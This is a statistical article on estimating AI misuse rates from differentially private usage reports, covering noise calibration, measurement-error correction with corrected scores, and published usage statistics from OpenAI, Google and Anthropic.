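# Estimating AI misuse rates from differentially private usage reports with corrected scores

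## Privacy noise and measurement error: the background

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about people without revealing much about any one of them. Data holders usually meet it by adding random noise to each figure before release. Companies that run AI chatbots have begun to publish usage statistics in this form. Regulators and researchers who want to know the misuse rate, meaning the share of messages, conversations or users that actually meet a stated definition of misuse, have to estimate it from these noisy figures.

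*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google Research system that summarises chatbot conversations under differential privacy, and lists detecting uses that violate safety policies among the reasons for wanting such summaries. The paper contrasts this system with Clio, an earlier tool for Claude conversations that instructs a language model to remove personal details and then releases only large clusters. Clio's protection depends on how well a particular model follows its prompts, so it can't be expressed as a formula. Differential privacy does provide a formula, which outsiders can also use to work out how much random error is in each figure. Statisticians have long studied how to handle such error in recorded variables, which they call measurement error, and much of that work applies here.

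### The guarantee

The standard definition comes from Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a 2006 conference paper. Take two datasets x and x′ that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. A mechanism M, which is a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into an output, is ε-differentially private if for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs

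Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The probabilities here are over the random draws inside the mechanism, with the data held fixed. The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 1, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 2.72, and at ε = 0.04 by a factor of at most 1.04. Suppose an attacker tests whether a given record is in the data and accepts a 5% false alarm rate. The inequality limits her chance of correctly detecting the record to 13.6% at ε = 1 and to 5.2% at ε = 0.04, which is barely better than the 5% she would get by guessing.

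A common relaxation adds a number δ to the right-hand side. This number has to be very small, because a procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the relaxed inequality even at ε = 0. With a million records and a δ of one in a million, that procedure would expose one record on average. Dwork and colleagues therefore treat the relaxed version as similar in meaning to the strict one when δ is much smaller than one over the number of records.

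The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as "one record", the unit of privacy. Liu and colleagues use a conversation as the unit. In the documentation of Signals, a public dataset on how people use ChatGPT, OpenAI promises protection for each message. This promise is much weaker for heavy users than it may look, because the bound for k records taken together is kε. Someone who sent 50 messages under a message-level ε of 1 has a combined ε of 50, which lets the probability of an output change by a factor of up to e^50, too large a bound to give meaningful protection.

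### How ε sets the noise

The scale of the noise depends on the privacy budget and on the statistic's sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that one protected unit can change the statistic. If the unit is a conversation, a count of flagged conversations has sensitivity 1. A table that sorts conversations into non-overlapping categories also has sensitivity 1, since each conversation falls in only one cell. If the unit is a user, and one user can account for up to 200 flagged conversations, the sensitivity of the count is 200 unless the provider sets a contribution cap, which limits how many records each user can add.

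The Laplace mechanism adds a random draw V to the true count. V has density (1/2b) × e^(−|v|/b), where the scale b equals Δ/ε, so its mean is zero and its variance is 2b². This density provides the privacy guarantee because moving the true count by Δ changes the density of the noisy count at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which is e^ε.

When a count has sensitivity 1, the Laplace noise added at ε = 1 has a scale of 1, a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. At ε = 0.04 the scale is 25, the variance 1,250 and the standard deviation 35.4. About 95% of Laplace draws fall within three scales of zero, so the noised count will usually be within 3 of the true count at ε = 1 and within 75 at ε = 0.04. The size of the noise doesn't depend on the size of the count, so an error of 75 is almost 19% of a true count of 400 flagged conversations but only about 0.2% of 40,000. Strong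 privacy therefore causes much larger relative errors for rare categories of use, which normally include misuse, than for common ones.

Gaussian noise is the main alternative. It has thinner tails than Laplace noise but cannot satisfy the strict inequality, so it always comes with a δ. The OpenAI documentation gives the exact condition that the standard deviation σ must meet:

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε × Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

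where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For Δ = 1, ε = 1 and δ of one in 100,000, the smallest σ that works is about 3.7, more than twice the Laplace figure. The advantage appears when one record feeds many statistics. Laplace noise has to cover the sum of the changes a record can cause, whereas Gaussian noise has to cover only the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 sensitivity). If one message appears in twenty tables and can move one count in each by 1, Laplace noise at ε = 1 needs a standard deviation of 28.3 on every count, and Gaussian noise with the same δ needs 16.7.

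Both distributions are continuous, which is awkward for counts and unsafe on a computer. Earlier work by Ilya Mironov showed that the low-order digits of a naive implementation's output often reveal the true value. Canonne, Kamath and Steinke (2020), in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*, analyse a version of the Gaussian that gives each integer v a probability proportional to e^(−v²/2σ²). Its variance is at most σ², so using σ² as the variance is slightly conservative.

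They set σ² = Δ²/ε², which for Δ = 1 and ε = 1 means a standard deviation of no more than 1. That is much smaller than 3.7, but the ε here belongs to a different guarantee, concentrated differential privacy, which is easier to add up over many releases. By the conversion that Canonne and colleagues quote, a concentrated ε of 1 corresponds to an ordinary ε of about 5.3 at a δ of one in 100,000. An analyst therefore can't work out the amount of noise from ε alone. She needs either σ itself or ε together with the mechanism and the privacy definition.

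All of this assumes that the provider holds exact counts and adds noise once, at the end. If each record were randomised separately before collection, as in the survey technique of randomised response, the error in the count would grow with the number of records. With a million records and ε = 1, the standard deviation of the estimated count would be about 960, compared with 1.41 for the Laplace mechanism.

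### What an outsider may know and do

Processing a mechanism's output cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, provided the processing does not use the original data. Dwork and colleagues prove this for any function, randomised or not. A researcher may therefore correct, combine and model noised counts freely. The provider can also round or rearrange the figures before publishing them, which can make the researcher's work harder.

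The provider can also publish the noise distribution. The privacy guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the whole design of the mechanism, as long as the particular noise values drawn stay secret. Gong (2020), in *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy*, contrasts this with older practice at statistical agencies, which swapped values between records and seldom disclosed how many they had swapped or which variables. Analysts had little choice but to ignore the swapping. Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025) followed the newer practice in *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, developing documentation of the noise in privacy-protected Wikipedia pageview data.

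This disclosure matters for Bayesian analysis. Gong proves that an analyst who wants correct answers across the full range of models and questions must use the actual mechanism with its actual parameters. Any other assumed noise distribution will give a wrong answer to some question.

### Classical measurement error

Write X for the true count, V for the privacy noise and W for the noised count. Then

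W = X + V, with V independent of X and with mean zero.

Statisticians call this classical additive measurement error. It does not bias averages, since the mean of W equals the mean of X, but it can bias regression estimates.

Suppose a researcher has figures for many regions and wants to know how reported fraud, Y, rises with the number of flagged conversations. Her model is Y = α + βX + e, where e is ordinary scatter unrelated to X, but she has only W. If she regresses Y on W anyway, the slope she gets in a large sample is Cov(W, Y)/Var(W). The noise V is independent of both X and e, so the numerator is Cov(X + V, α + βX + e) = β × Var(X). The denominator is Var(X) + Var(V). Her slope therefore tends to

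β × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(V)).

Noise always makes the fraction less than 1, and this shrinkage is called attenuation. If the true regional counts have a standard deviation of 50, their variance is 2,500. Laplace noise at ε = 0.04 adds 1,250 to the variance, so the researcher finds two thirds of the true slope. At ε = 1 the noise adds only 2, and the slope shrinks by less than a tenth of a percent. Collecting data from more regions narrows the confidence interval but does not correct the shrinkage.

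Gong shows the effect of privacy noise in a small simulation with ten pairs of values. The x values average 10 with variance 10, the true slope is 4, and both variables have Laplace noise added at ε = 0.25. This noise has variance 32, so the formula gives a large-sample slope of 0.95 instead of 4. The usual 95% confidence regions, computed as if the data were exact, rarely covered the true values. Regions from a model that included the noise were wider but usually covered them. At ε = 1, the noise variance falls to 2, the formula gives a slope of 3.33, and the analysis that ignored the noise performed far better.

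Zero-mean noise in W biases the estimated slope, even if the estimator would otherwise be unbiased, because the slope depends on the square of W and the noise does not cancel when squared. The average of W² exceeds the average of X² by Var(V). Noise in Y alone leaves the slope unbiased but less precise. With several noisy variables, the bias does not always shrink the estimates toward zero. *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, by Evans and King, who worked on a very large Facebook dataset, lists exaggerated effects and switched signs among the possible results.

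For the simple regression, we correct the estimate by subtracting Var(V) from the denominator. Corrected scores extend this idea to other models. The score is the derivative of the log-likelihood, and a corrected score is a function of the noisy data whose average over the noise equals the score on the true data. *Tweedie Calculus* (Torres, 2026) traces the idea of a corrected score to Stefanski (1989) and Nakamura (1990).

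Any such repair needs Var(V). Privacy noise is an unusually favourable case, because researchers in medicine and economics generally have to estimate the error from extra data. In nutrition, according to the *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, that usually means repeating the dietary questionnaire for some of the participants, or giving them a second, better instrument if the errors may be systematic. The correction can depend heavily on the method chosen. For one fatty-acid ratio, *Measurement error adjustment in essential fatty acid intake* reports an attenuation factor of 0.426 using biomarkers and 0.655 using repeat measurements, so a researcher would multiply her slope by 2.3 or by 1.5. Other factors in the biomarker analysis were as low as 0.046, which would mean multiplying by more than twenty.

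The distribution of privacy noise doesn't have to be estimated, because the provider chose it and can publish its variance. The noise is also independent of the true values because a random number generator produced it, whereas a nutritionist has to assume that measurement errors are independent and may well be wrong. Both points apply only to the count just after the noise is added.

### Four layers between misuse and a published figure

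Gong treats privacy noise as one part of total survey error, survey statisticians' term for all the errors that make a published number differ from the true value. For a report on AI misuse, it helps to separate this error into four layers.

- **The log.** A provider can count only the records it has and chooses to include. A report on consumer accounts may leave out business customers, and no provider sees what people do with a model on their own machines.
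- **The classifier.** Software, often a language model with a prompt, decides which logged records to mark as misuse. It misses some cases and marks some innocent ones. The share it marks is the flag rate.
- **The privacy noise.** Adding it to the true number of flags gives the noised count.
- **The processing afterwards.** The provider may round the noised count, convert it to a share or withhold it if it is small. What comes out is the published figure.

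Version 1.0 of the OpenAI Signals data covers topics of use, not misuse. Each month, a language model labelled a sample of 100,000 consumer messages. Gaussian noise was then added, and the results were normalised and rounded.

A hypothetical example shows how much the layers of error can differ in size. Suppose people hold a million conversations in a month and 1,000 of them are misuse, a rate of 0.1%. The log covers 800,000 conversations, of which 600 are misuse. The classifier catches 80% of those, which is 480, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, which is 799, for a total of 1,279. Laplace noise at ε = 0.04 then changes the total by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 35. The provider divides the result by 800,000, gets about 0.16%, and publishes 0.2%. Rounding to a tenth of a percentage point can hide a difference of up to 400 conversations either way, more than ten times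 the standard deviation of the noise. Even if the provider had published the noised count itself, a perfect correction for the noise would only recover the 1,279 flags. Knowing the noise distribution doesn't help estimate the 600 cases of misuse in the log or the 1,000 in the full traffic.

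## What AI providers publish and how much noise is in it

To correct for privacy noise, an outsider needs to know how much of it a report contains. OpenAI publishes enough about its ChatGPT usage statistics for a reader to calculate the noise to within about 5%. Google has published figures on Gemini under a much stricter privacy guarantee, but it left out details needed for the calculation. Neither company's figures measure misuse. The published numbers closest to a measure of misuse, such as Anthropic's count of banned accounts, have no stated privacy noise.

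### What a report has to disclose

An outsider needs five things from a report:

1. The distribution of the noise and its scale, meaning σ for Gaussian noise or b for Laplace noise. If the provider leaves out the scale, it can still give the ingredients: the privacy definition, ε, δ and the sensitivity.
2. The unit of privacy, which is a message in some reports and a user in others.
3. Any contribution cap. A cap reduces the noise but also removes records. If a provider counts at most 10 flagged conversations per user, someone with 200 adds only 10 to the total.
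4. The sample size and the number of records the provider sampled from. The sample size sets the sampling error. Both numbers affect the privacy noise too if the provider has used the sampling as a reason to add less of it.
5. Every step after the noise, such as rounding or dropping small counts, with the thresholds.

Some evidence suggests that people can use this information when they get it. Triedman and colleagues gave 15 people with data science experience two versions of the same Wikipedia pageview data, one rounded and one with differentially private noise, along with documentation for each. They understood rounding easily, but felt better equipped to run simulations and build confidence intervals with the differentially private version. With both versions, they struggled to work out how uncertainty accumulates over several figures.

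It helps if a report states whether the provider drew the noise separately for each figure. If it did, and each monthly count has noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in a twelve-month total has a standard deviation of √12 × σ, or about 3.5σ. An analyst who added up the twelve standard deviations would get 12σ and greatly overestimate the noise.

### OpenAI Signals

OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, last updated in October 2026, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It gives shares by topic, work or personal use, region, age group and type of first name. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Download data and methodology*, call this release version 3.0 and refer readers to a data dictionary for the methods. The only noise settings known in detail are in the version 1.0 dictionary, from February 2026, and they apply to the newer data only if OpenAI has kept them.

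Under those settings, OpenAI weights each of the 100,000 messages in a month's sample so that each day counts in proportion to its real traffic, with no weight above 1.5. It then adds up the weights in each table cell and adds a separate Gaussian draw to each total. For example, to get the share of messages from people with typically masculine names, OpenAI adds noise to each of the masculine and feminine counts before dividing.

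The guarantee protects individual messages, with ε = 2 and δ = 1/N, where N is the number of messages that the relevant users sent in the period. This δ is about as large as the definition allows. The dictionary doesn't give σ or N, but a reader can work out σ from the other information in it.

**Sensitivity.** The dictionary lists 24 tables. The cells within a table don't overlap, so one message can affect at most one cell per table, by at most 1.5. Some tables cover only India and others only the United States, and no message comes from both, so OpenAI puts the maximum number of tables that one message can enter at 21. The L2 sensitivity is therefore

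Δ = √(21 × 1.5²) = √47.25 ≈ 6.87.

**The credit for sampling.** Most messages never enter the sample, and a message outside the sample can't affect the results. OpenAI uses this fact to justify adding less noise. Suppose each message enters the sample with probability s, and the analysis of the sample meets the guarantee with some budget ε′. With probability 1 − s the message is absent, and the output has the same distribution as if nobody had sent it. With probability s the message is present and can multiply the probability of an output by at most e^ε′. On average, then, the message can multiply that probability by at most 1 − s + s × e^ε′. Setting this equal to e^ε and solving gives

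ε′ = ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/s).

The same reasoning gives δ′ = δ/s. OpenAI takes the result from *On Sampling, Anonymization, and Differential Privacy* (Li, Qardaji and Su, 2011). *Accuracy Gains from Privacy Amplification Through Sampling for Differential Privacy* (2021) has the same formula for simple random samples.

To use it we need a value for N. People were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, an article from the United Nations University. Over a 31-day month that makes about 78 billion. This is an assumption, because traffic has changed since then and Signals leaves out some accounts. It makes s equal to 100,000 divided by 78 billion, or about one in 780,000. Then

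ε′ = ln(1 + 6.389 × 780,000) ≈ 15.4,

δ′ = (1/N) ÷ (100,000/N) = 1/100,000.

N cancels out of δ′, so that value doesn't depend on the assumption.

**Solving for σ.** The last step is to put Δ, ε′ and δ′ into the exact Gaussian condition given earlier and search numerically for the smallest σ that satisfies it. At σ = 2.4, the left side of the condition is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is too large. At σ = 2.5, it is about 0.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is smaller than necessary. The two sides are equal at σ ≈ 2.43 weighted messages. In a monthly sample of 100,000, about 95% of the draws will therefore fall within 5 messages of zero.

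*Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) introduced this way of setting σ because the older textbook formula, σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, is not valid when ε is large. An analyst who used the older formula to reconstruct the Signals noise would get σ = 2.16 from these inputs, which is too small. That σ would meet the exact condition only with a δ′ of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, 26 times the permitted value.

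The guess about N has very little effect on σ, because N affects ε′ only through a logarithm. If N were 30 billion, σ would be 2.56, and if N were 150 billion, it would be 2.36. The sampling credit has a much larger effect. Without it, OpenAI would have had to use ε = 2 and δ = 1/N directly, and σ would have been about 21.9, nine times as large. Part of that increase comes from the much smaller δ, since σ would be 13.7 with ε = 2 and δ held at 1/100,000.

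The credit applies only while attackers don't know which messages are in the sample. If an attacker knew that a particular message was in it, the remaining guarantee would be ε′ = 15.4, which lets the probability of an output change by a factor of about five million. Li and colleagues also warn that guarantees relying on an attacker's uncertainty probably don't add up in a simple way over repeated releases. These privacy weaknesses don't hurt the analyst, who benefits from the smaller noise.

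Signals does not cap contributions per user, and its sample is so small that a cap is hardly necessary. A user who sends 1,000 messages in a month has roughly a 1 in 780 chance of any of them being sampled.

The noise matters most in small cells. For a topic with 10,000 sampled messages, a standard deviation of 2.43 is about 0.02% of the count. For a cell with 50 messages, such as an uncommon topic in a small US state, it is about 5%. Sampling error is larger than the noise in both cases, and in big cells the error from rounding the normalised shares to three decimal places is also larger than the noise.

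### Google's Urania system and the Gemini image study

Google's Urania system groups conversations by subject and publishes a short description of each group. Liu and colleagues set it up so that every step which looks at the conversations together spends part of the privacy budget:

- A language model summarises each conversation, and another model turns the summary into a list of numbers, so that similar conversations end up close together.
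- A differentially private clustering algorithm finds the centres of the groups. It publishes only the centres, because revealing which conversation belongs to which group would break the guarantee.
- The system adds noise to the size of each group and skips any group whose noised size is below a threshold.
- A language model picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations in the group, from a fixed list. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones.
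- A language model writes the description from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

The noise in the group sizes and keyword counts has a discrete Laplace distribution, which gives each integer v a probability proportional to e^(−ε|v|). One conversation changes one group size by 1, but it can change five keyword counts, so the keyword noise uses ε/5. With ε = 1 for each task, the standard deviation is about 1.4 for a group size and 7.1 for a keyword count. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for the steps.

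Liu and colleagues tested several privacy budgets on a public collection of chatbot conversations. The strictest setting had a total budget of 5, with 2 for clustering and 1 each for keyword counts, group sizes and building the keyword list. The loosest had a total of 17. Going from the loosest to the strictest reduced the number of groups from about 3,700 to 300. The loosest setting recovered 72% of the topics found by a version of the system without privacy protection, and the strictest recovered 8%.

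The missing topics may be a bigger problem for studying misuse than the noise in the remaining counts. A rare type of misuse could be missing from a report because the clustering never gives it its own group or because its group is too small to pass the threshold. Liu and colleagues suspected that their clustering systematically left out certain types of conversation, but they couldn't tell from their evaluation which ones.

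Google later used Urania on real traffic. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied how people make and edit images with Gemini. They sorted 2.1 million conversations from 90 days in early 2026, containing over 5.2 million prompts, into about 800 clusters under five headings, such as marketing and education. They also had a model answer 21 yes/no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user asked to remove an object. The unit of privacy is a conversation, and the total privacy budget for every statistic in the paper is ε ≤ 0.04 with δ = 0. That is 125 times smaller than the budget in the strictest Urania experiment.

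The study states a very strong privacy guarantee but doesn't give the distribution or scale of the noise. The appendix contains a correlation chart, example prompts and ranked lists of keywords, but no noise settings. An analyst could reasonably guess that the noise is discrete Laplace, since Urania normally uses that, but she couldn't work out its scale, which depends on the sampling rate and on how Google divided the privacy budget among the statistics. Tucker-Ray and colleagues mention random sampling as part of the privacy accounting but don't give the rate.

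A rough calculation shows how much depends on those missing numbers. Suppose Google spent the entire budget on the 21 yes/no questions and divided it equally. If it took no credit for sampling, each question would get an ε of about 0.0019, and Laplace noise would have a standard deviation of 742 conversations. If it sampled one conversation in 1,000 and took the credit, the budget within the sample would rise from 0.04 to

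ln(1 + 1,000 × (e^0.04 − 1)) ≈ 3.73,

or 0.18 for each question, and the standard deviation would be about 8. An average cluster has roughly 2,600 conversations. The noise in a percentage for that cluster could therefore have a standard deviation of 28 percentage points or of 0.3, and both would be consistent with the published ε.

Tucker-Ray and colleagues rank countries by how often users ask for precise positioning of objects, with Germany at 28.2% and the United States at 28.1%. Nobody outside Google can tell whether the noise is large enough to have reversed that order. The researchers describe their results as directional and not necessarily precise, and they note that the privacy protections prevented them from checking the model's labels against the conversations.

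A third release, *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025), describes how Google studies the topics of transcripts in Recorder, its voice recording app for Pixel phones. A language model sorts the transcripts into topics inside secure hardware that Google's staff can't see into, and only noised totals leave the hardware. The differential privacy guarantee is at the user level, with ε = 1. Google has published the code and configuration, so outsiders can inspect the mechanism, but the announcement shows only a chart of the topics, without the counts an analyst would need.

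The three releases compare with the checklist as follows.

| | Signals 1.0 | Gemini image study | Recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian; a reader can calculate σ | ε ≤ 0.04, δ = 0; no distribution or scale | ε = 1; mechanism in public code |
| Unit of privacy | Message | Conversation | User |
| Contribution cap | None per user | No information | No figure in the announcement |
| Sample | 100,000 messages a month; N missing | 2.1 million conversations; sampling rate missing | No figure in the announcement |
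| Other processing | Normalising and rounding | Removal of clusters under 50 conversations | Chart without counts |

Only Signals gives enough information to calculate the noise in a specific published number. It also has the weakest unit of privacy of the three, and its ε of 2 is 50 times that of the image study. A small ε in a report better protects the people in the data, but an analyst can do more with a moderate ε and full documentation.

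### Clio and other systems without a formal guarantee

Much of what AI companies publish about usage comes from systems that don't add noise. The best documented is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built to study conversations with Claude. As described earlier, Clio leaves out personal details and small clusters. It also drops clusters that come from too few separate accounts. A final model then removes any cluster descriptions that still contain private details.

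Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to Clio because it produces rich text. They instead audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) later found in *CLIOPATRA* that private details could leak from a local copy of Clio. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio by testing how well an attacker could tell whether a sensitive conversation was in the data. The attack scored 0.58 on the simplified Clio and 0.53 on Urania, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The gap is small, and the stronger argument for Urania is that its guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks people have tried.

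Of these systems, Clio has the clearest connection to misuse. Anthropic has used it to find coordinated abuse that isn't visible in any single conversation, including a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, which it then banned. It has also used Clio to find where its safety classifiers flag too much or too little. The company has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* reports that groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and that Anthropic released the aggregate data.

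Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in Google's largest usage study, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*. They analysed 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. They removed identifying details, summarised the conversations twice and discarded any cluster with fewer than 10 users. Their description of the privacy measures doesn't include differential privacy.

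A percentage from Clio or ATLAS has no privacy noise to correct, but it has errors from the model's labels and from the missing small clusters, and the distribution of those errors is unknown. Tamkin and colleagues found that Clio put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations into the right broad category. That result is encouraging for common topics but gives little information about a type of misuse that makes up one conversation in a thousand, because a few wrong labels among the other 999 could outnumber the real cases.

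### Counts of misuse

No AI provider is known to publish misuse counts with differential privacy as of early December 2026. Signals has no category for misuse, so a request for help with malware would probably appear under "Technical help" with ordinary programming. The Gemini image study covers five legitimate types of use, and the Recorder release covers the subjects of voice recordings. Liu and colleagues tested Urania on summarising conversations in general, not on counting policy violations.

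Companies do publish enforcement counts, which record the actions they took. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic reports the following for January to June 2026:

- 11.4 million banned accounts
- 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded
- 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation

Anthropic mentions no privacy noise or privacy budget for these numbers, and it gives no total number of accounts to divide by. The NCMEC reports are broken down by type: 12,614 matches with known material, 2,018 items of new material that a classifier found, and 193 other reports. These add up to 14,825, which is 254 fewer than the stated total. In a differentially private release, separate noise in each figure could cause a gap like that, and an analyst who knew σ could check whether 254 was plausible. Anthropic states no noise here, so the breakdown may leave out a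 type of report, or there may be an error.

Even an exact count of bans is a poor measure of misuse. Anthropic can ban an account for using Claude from an unsupported country, which has nothing to do with harmful content. One person can open many accounts, and a banned account may have had one bad conversation or hundreds. The number of bans also rises when a company detects misuse better, even if misuse stays the same. Some bans were mistakes, since about 11% of appeals succeeded. But users appealed only about 3.5% of bans, and those with a good case were probably more likely to appeal.

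The closest thing to a usable misuse statistic would be an extra Signals table counting flagged and unflagged messages. Each message could then enter up to 22 tables instead of 21, which would raise σ, the standard deviation of the privacy noise, from 2.43 to about 2.5. If the classifier flagged 0.1% of traffic, a month's sample would contain about 100 flagged messages. The standard deviation would be about 2.5% of that count for the privacy noise and about 10% for the sampling error.

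## Estimating one misuse rate from a noised count

Suppose a provider randomly samples n conversations from a month's traffic and its classifier flags X of them. The provider publishes n exactly, along with the noised count W = X + V and the variance σ² of the privacy noise V. An outsider wants to estimate p, the flag rate for the whole month's traffic, which equals the misuse rate only if the classifier makes no mistakes. The theory of corrected scores gives the estimate W/n, which is the usual formula X/n with W in place of X. The noise increases the standard error and can make a low rate impossible to tell apart from zero.

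### The corrected score for a count

If the analyst could see X, she would start from the binomial log-likelihood, which measures how well each value of p fits the data. Leaving out a term that doesn't involve p, it is

ℓ(X; p) = X log p + (n − X) log(1 − p).

Its derivative with respect to p is the score:

s(X; p) = X/p − (n − X)/(1 − p) = (X − np) / (p(1 − p)).

Setting the score to zero gives the usual estimate, X/n.

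She only has W, so she uses a corrected score s* instead. Written as a formula, the definition given earlier is

E[s*(W; p) | X] = s(X; p) for every X and every p.

The corrected score s* averages to the true score s over the privacy noise, with the true count held fixed. At the correct value of p, the true score averages zero over repeated samples, so the corrected score does too. Solving s* = 0 therefore gives an estimate that approaches the correct value as the data grow. A corrected log-likelihood ℓ* averages to the true log-likelihood ℓ in the same way, and under mild conditions its derivative is a corrected score.

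In *Unbiased Estimation of a Nonlinear Function of a Normal Mean* (1989), Stefanski called such functions unbiased scores and derived them for normally distributed errors. Nakamura used the current name, corrected scores, in *Corrected score function for errors-in-variables models* (1990), which covers generalised linear models, including linear and Poisson regression. Nakamura's version requires the error variance to be known, as *MEBoost* (2017) explains, and here that variance is the published σ².

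For a single count the correction is trivial. The binomial score contains X but no square or other curved function of X, and W averages to X over the noise. Replacing X with W gives

s*(W; p) = (W − np) / (p(1 − p)),

and setting this to zero gives W/n. The regression slope discussed earlier did need correcting, because it depends on the square of the noisy variable.

### The standard error

The curvature of the corrected log-likelihood at its peak doesn't give a valid standard error, because it leaves out the privacy noise. Statisticians often use this curvature because a sharp peak means that nearby values of p fit much worse. Here, the second derivative at p̂ = W/n is −n/(p̂(1 − p̂)), which gives a variance of p̂(1 − p̂)/n, with no term for the noise variance σ². A different noise draw would have shifted the whole curve left or right, and the curvature of one curve doesn't measure that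 shift.

The correct variance follows directly from W = X + V:

Var(W/n) = p(1 − p)/n + σ²/n².

*Interval Estimation for Binomial Proportions Under Differential Privacy* (Kao and Reiter, 2025) uses this formula with σ² = 2/ε² for Laplace noise. The left term is the sampling error and the right term is the privacy noise.

The sandwich formula, which Stefanski recommends for corrected scores in general, gives the same result if the analyst applies it properly. It divides the variance of the score by the square of the score's average slope. Standard software estimates that variance from the scatter of the scores across records. Here the only record is W, whose corrected score is zero at the estimate, so the software would report a standard error of zero. The analyst has to enter σ² directly or use several noised counts, such as twelve monthly ones, whose scatter includes the noise.

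Whether to include the sampling term depends on the question. If the provider ran its classifier on every conversation and the analyst only wants to know how many it flagged last month, the count has no sampling error and its variance is σ². She needs the sampling term if the count comes from a random sample of conversations, or if she is using the month to estimate an underlying rate.

For example, in a sample of a million conversations with a true flag rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of flags is 100, and the sampling error has a standard deviation of 10. The table shows results with Laplace noise added under three privacy settings. "User, cap 20" means user-level privacy where each user contributes at most 20 flagged conversations, which makes the sensitivity 20. The intervals assume a noised count of exactly 100.

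| Unit of privacy and ε | Standard deviation of the noise | Total standard deviation | 95% interval, flags per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 10.0 | 80 to 120 |
| Conversation, ε = 1 | 1.4 | 10.1 | 80 to 120 |
| Conversation, ε = 0.04 | 35.4 | 36.7 | 28 to 172 |
| User, cap 20, ε = 1 | 28.3 | 30.0 | 41 to 159 |

At ε = 1 with conversation-level privacy, the noise adds almost nothing to the total error. Protecting whole users at the same ε triples the total error. An analyst who used the curvature at ε = 0.04 would report an interval of 80 to 120, and intervals built that way would contain the true rate only about half the time. Intervals built with the full variance formula contain it about 94% of the time. This is slightly below 95% because Laplace noise has heavier tails than the normal distribution, which is where the factor of 1.96 comes from.

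### Counts near zero and below it

Privacy noise can make a count negative. At ε = 0.04, the noised count is below zero about a third of the time when the true count is 10, and half the time when the true count is zero.

If W = −20, the corrected log-likelihood is −20 log p + (n + 20) log(1 − p). As p approaches zero, −20 log p grows without limit, so the function has no maximum between 0 and 1. A program that searches for one will stop at the lower limit its author set, perhaps 0.0000000001, and report that as the estimate. The corrected score still has a solution, W/n, which is −20 in a million. Stefanski found that in other models, too, the corrected log-likelihood often has no sensible maximum, while the corrected score still leads to a good estimate.

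The true misuse rate can't be negative, but an estimate of −20 in a million is still worth recording because averages over many counts are unbiased only if the negative estimates are kept. Replacing them with zero pushes the average up. To report the rate for a single month, the analyst needs an interval that contains only possible rates.

Kao and Reiter compare several ways to build one. The simplest is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, using the variance formula above. In their simulations with 100 records, a true proportion of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, almost 90% of these intervals extended below 0 or above 1. They prefer a Bayesian interval. For each candidate p, the analyst calculates how probable the noised count is by summing over every true count k that could have produced it:

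f(W | p) = Σₖ Binomial(k; n, p) × (ε/2) e^(−ε|W − k|).

She then multiplies by a prior distribution for p, rescales the result to sum to one, and cuts off 2.5% of the probability at each end. With a uniform prior and 100 records, these intervals contained the true proportion 94.3% to 97.0% of the time. In the setting where most simple intervals went out of range, the Bayesian intervals were also shorter, with an average length of 0.44 compared with 0.57.

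Kao and Reiter didn't test proportions below 0.1, and at rates as low as those of misuse, the choice of prior can matter a great deal. Suppose n is a million, ε is 0.04 and the noised count W is −20. With a uniform prior, the rate is below 76 in a million with 95% probability. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and lowers that limit to 49 in a million. With Laplace noise, these limits are the same for every negative W, because each extra flag in the true count makes a W of −20 or −200 less likely by the same factor.

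A noised count shows that flags exist only if it is larger than noise alone would plausibly produce. If the true count is zero, W is pure noise, and Laplace noise with scale b exceeds t with probability ½e^(−t/b). Setting this to 5% gives t = b × ln 10, or about 2.3b. At ε = 0.04 the scale is 25, so a noised count below about 58 is consistent with zero at the one-sided 5% level. At ε = 1, the threshold is 46 for user-level privacy with a cap of 20, and 2.3 for conversation-level privacy.

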